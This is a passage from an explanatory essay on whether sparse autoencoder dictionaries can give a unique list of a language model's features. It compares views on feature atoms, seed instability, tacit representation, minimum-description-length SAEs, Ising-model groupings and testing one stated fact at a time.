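Researchers who agree on these measurements disagree about what they mean. If Peng and colleagues are right that atoms exist, differences in vocabulary are a temporary effect of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They compare dictionaries with natural languages, practically all of which have words for the concepts on linguists' Swadesh lists, such as "I", "river", "knee" and "to drink". They suggest that the need to describe many situations with few words pushes vocabularies towards the same concepts. They also speculate that different AI models share one set of atoms and that larger models learn more of them.

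This view has an advantage over its rivals because it led to specific predictions that could have failed. As predicted, many features of small dictionaries persisted in larger ones, and a lost general feature returned. The comparison with languages works less well for continuous properties. Languages that all have a word for "river" still divide the colour spectrum in different places, much as different SAEs divide the days of the week differently.

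A more direct objection is that scaling should make dictionaries more alike, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds seem to diverge as they grow. They found less agreement in larger dictionaries and at higher k, although Peng and colleagues recommend increasing both.

A defender of atoms could reply that the theory guarantees only the most common ones, so the number of shared latents matters more than the percentage. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared about 13,800 of them (42%), while two with 131,000 shared about 39,000 (30%). But the smaller pair was trained on Pythia 160M and the larger on Llama 3 8B, so the increase may not be due to dictionary size. A better test would be to train SAEs with several seeds at each size on one model, and check whether the shared set keeps growing with size and still includes the latents shared at smaller sizes.

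Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, treat dictionaries as tools. They judge a dictionary by how well it suits the task, whether or not its latents are the model's true units.

Smith's essay goes further and questions whether a complete list could exist. Smith separates a weak hypothesis, that models represent many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak hypothesis is now good, but finding many examples doesn't show that models represent everything as directions. A list of features would describe a model completely only if the strong hypothesis were true and each direction had a meaning that people could understand in isolation.

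Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". A direction might also be essential to a model without representing anything in the text. Many computer programs contain a variable that counts how often a step has run, and nobody could work out its purpose from the program's inputs and outputs alone.

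A direction's meaning may also depend on how the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. Two researchers could therefore label the same latent differently and both be right about the cases they had studied.

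Smith's most serious challenge comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A system can behave as though it knows a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small procedures, with no internal statement of how knights move. Similarly, if the chess program AlphaZero chooses move A over move B after searching 200 moves ahead, it knows in some sense that A is better, but its reasons may exist only in the search as a whole. The best explanation of such knowledge would describe a procedure, and a dictionary of activations may have no entry for that knowledge.

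This also weakens a common argument for larger dictionaries. Models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature, and some researchers infer that the missing features must exist. Smith points out that this follows only if a model has no other way to hold a fact. In the comments on the essay, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions would count against the strong hypothesis. Its supporters could avoid the counterexample by defining "feature" more vaguely, but they would then be claiming less.

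An investigator looking for something unknown can't choose a dictionary by task, because they can't specify the task. They can use labelled examples to find which dictionary size is best for detecting legal text, but they can't label examples of a fact they haven't thought of. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task.

A tool's success also needs an explanation. When latents helped an auditor guess the user's gender, they were evidence of something in the fine-tuned model, however convenient the dictionary was. This is consistent with Smith's view that SAEs can find examples of worrying representations, but that a catalogue can't guarantee there are no others.

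A third view is that the stable units are subspaces or curved shapes, which each run divides differently. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such runs can be equally valid. They also found that these shapes affect a model's behavior. When they gradually moved a model's activations from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", its output probabilities changed smoothly. A position on the circle of days is closer to a fact than a latent for "Saturday or Sunday" is, because it shows which day the model represents.

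But a subspace shows only what can vary, and we can learn little about any particular fact from one as large as the region of GPT-2's unstable latents. Some facts also have no obvious continuous shape, such as the yes-or-no fact of whether the camera in the vault example shows the real room.

### Ways to get one list from many dictionaries

Even if no single dictionary is the right one, several together might determine a unique list. One could keep only what all adequate dictionaries agree on. Gerasimov and colleagues took a practical step towards this by building a pooled SAE from the latents that recur most often. It needed only a modest number of runs and scored about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench. But when the researchers trained a dictionary of highly reproducible latents further, some of its latents became less reproducible. This suggests that the less reproducible directions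 help with reconstruction, so discarding them may lose real information.

The rule also depends on which dictionaries count as adequate and what counts as agreement between them. Stricter thresholds for similarity or recurrence would leave fewer latents. If adequate dictionaries can be any size, perhaps no latent would remain, since a larger dictionary could always split it. For example, the nine-latent dictionary has no "blue" latent.

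Comparing facts after translation solves that problem, because "the shape is blue" follows from both dictionaries, but dictionaries can still differ in coverage. If the GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents counts as adequate, "make sure" drops off the list. The list can never contain more than the least informative dictionary does, so someone has to decide how informative a dictionary must be to count.

Another rule is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person. Among SAEs that are accurate enough, they choose the one that needs the fewest bits. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, and they call the result an MDL-SAE. For one activation, the number of bits is at most roughly

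L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each active latent's value. A larger dictionary may need fewer active latents, but identifying each of them takes more bits.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token, the formula gives about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With either figure, the ordinary SAE gives the shortest description, although its reconstruction loses some information and the other two lose none.

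Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have a latent for each property, or three latents that never occur together, for the first property alone, the second alone and both. To report whether a latent with probability p is active takes, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The table compares the two dictionaries when the properties are independent and when they usually occur together.

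| Inputs with both properties | Average active latents, two-latent dictionary | Average active latents, three-latent dictionary | Bits, two-latent dictionary | Bits, three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Sparsity alone favours splitting in both cases. Description length favours it only when the properties occur together often enough, in this example on more than about 2.5% of inputs.

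That threshold depends on the text as well as the model. Training an SAE on texts in which the two properties occur together more often could change the shortest dictionary, even if the model stayed the same.

Which dictionary has the shorter description also depends on the code. Suppose "animal" is active on 10% of inputs and "bird" on half of those. Coding these two latents independently takes 0.755 bits. If absorption restricts the "animal" latent to animals other than birds, the total falls to 0.573 bits, so the absorbed dictionary is shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code, which encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active. This takes 0.569 bits, so the dictionary with the general "animal" latent is now shorter. But a code that used the fact that the two absorbed latents never occur together would also take 0.569 bits, because the two dictionaries carry the same information.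 The difference in length came from the code and is not evidence about which dictionary the model uses.

The researcher must also choose how much error to allow, whether to measure it in the activations or in the model's predictions, and how precisely to record each value. These choices may still lead to sensible dictionaries. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used latents for pen strokes, while sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not train MDL-SAEs on a language model. In the weekday example, if all days are equally common, the seven tilings have the same error and description length, so the rule doesn't favor any of them.

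A researcher who thinks different runs divide up the same objects could report those objects instead of single latents. To find them, Bhalla and colleagues fit the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to the on-off patterns of the latents. The model gives each pair of latents a number called a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to be active together after accounting for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that tile one shape should therefore have strong couplings with each other, even if their directions are quite different.

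In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, this method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not identified before, for how uncertain or imprecise measurements are in scientific writing. But some latents respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping unreliable and describe it as a workaround until better methods exist.

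Someone must also decide how strong a coupling has to be to count and how many dimensions each object includes. A report that included every dimension of the activation would be the same for all SAEs but would contain no information about what the model represents.

The remaining option is to give up on a general list and test for one stated fact at a time. To test whether a model represents that the user is a woman, researchers could collect conversations where this is true and others where it is false. They would look for a way to read the answer from the activations, try it on new conversations, and check whether changing that part of the activation changes the model's advice. Differences in vocabulary between dictionaries would no longer matter, because any simple combination of latents could supply the answer. A dictionary with poor coverage would still fail the test, and a probe could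 read the answer from the activations without a dictionary.

The answer still depends on the examples and on the standard of proof. If every positive example contained "she" or "her", the test might detect pronouns instead of a belief about the user. A researcher who requires only that the information be readable will get more positive answers than one who requires evidence that the model uses it. AlphaZero's preference for move A might fail both tests at every point before the search ends, although its choice shows that it can work out which move is better.

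Two researchers who agree on the question, the examples and the standard should get the same answer, whichever SAEs they started with. Their dictionaries may still suggest different questions. If they exchange questions and test all of them, any remaining conflict is about the model's activations, not how their dictionaries divide them up. But they still won't test a fact that neither dictionary suggested and nobody thought to ask about.
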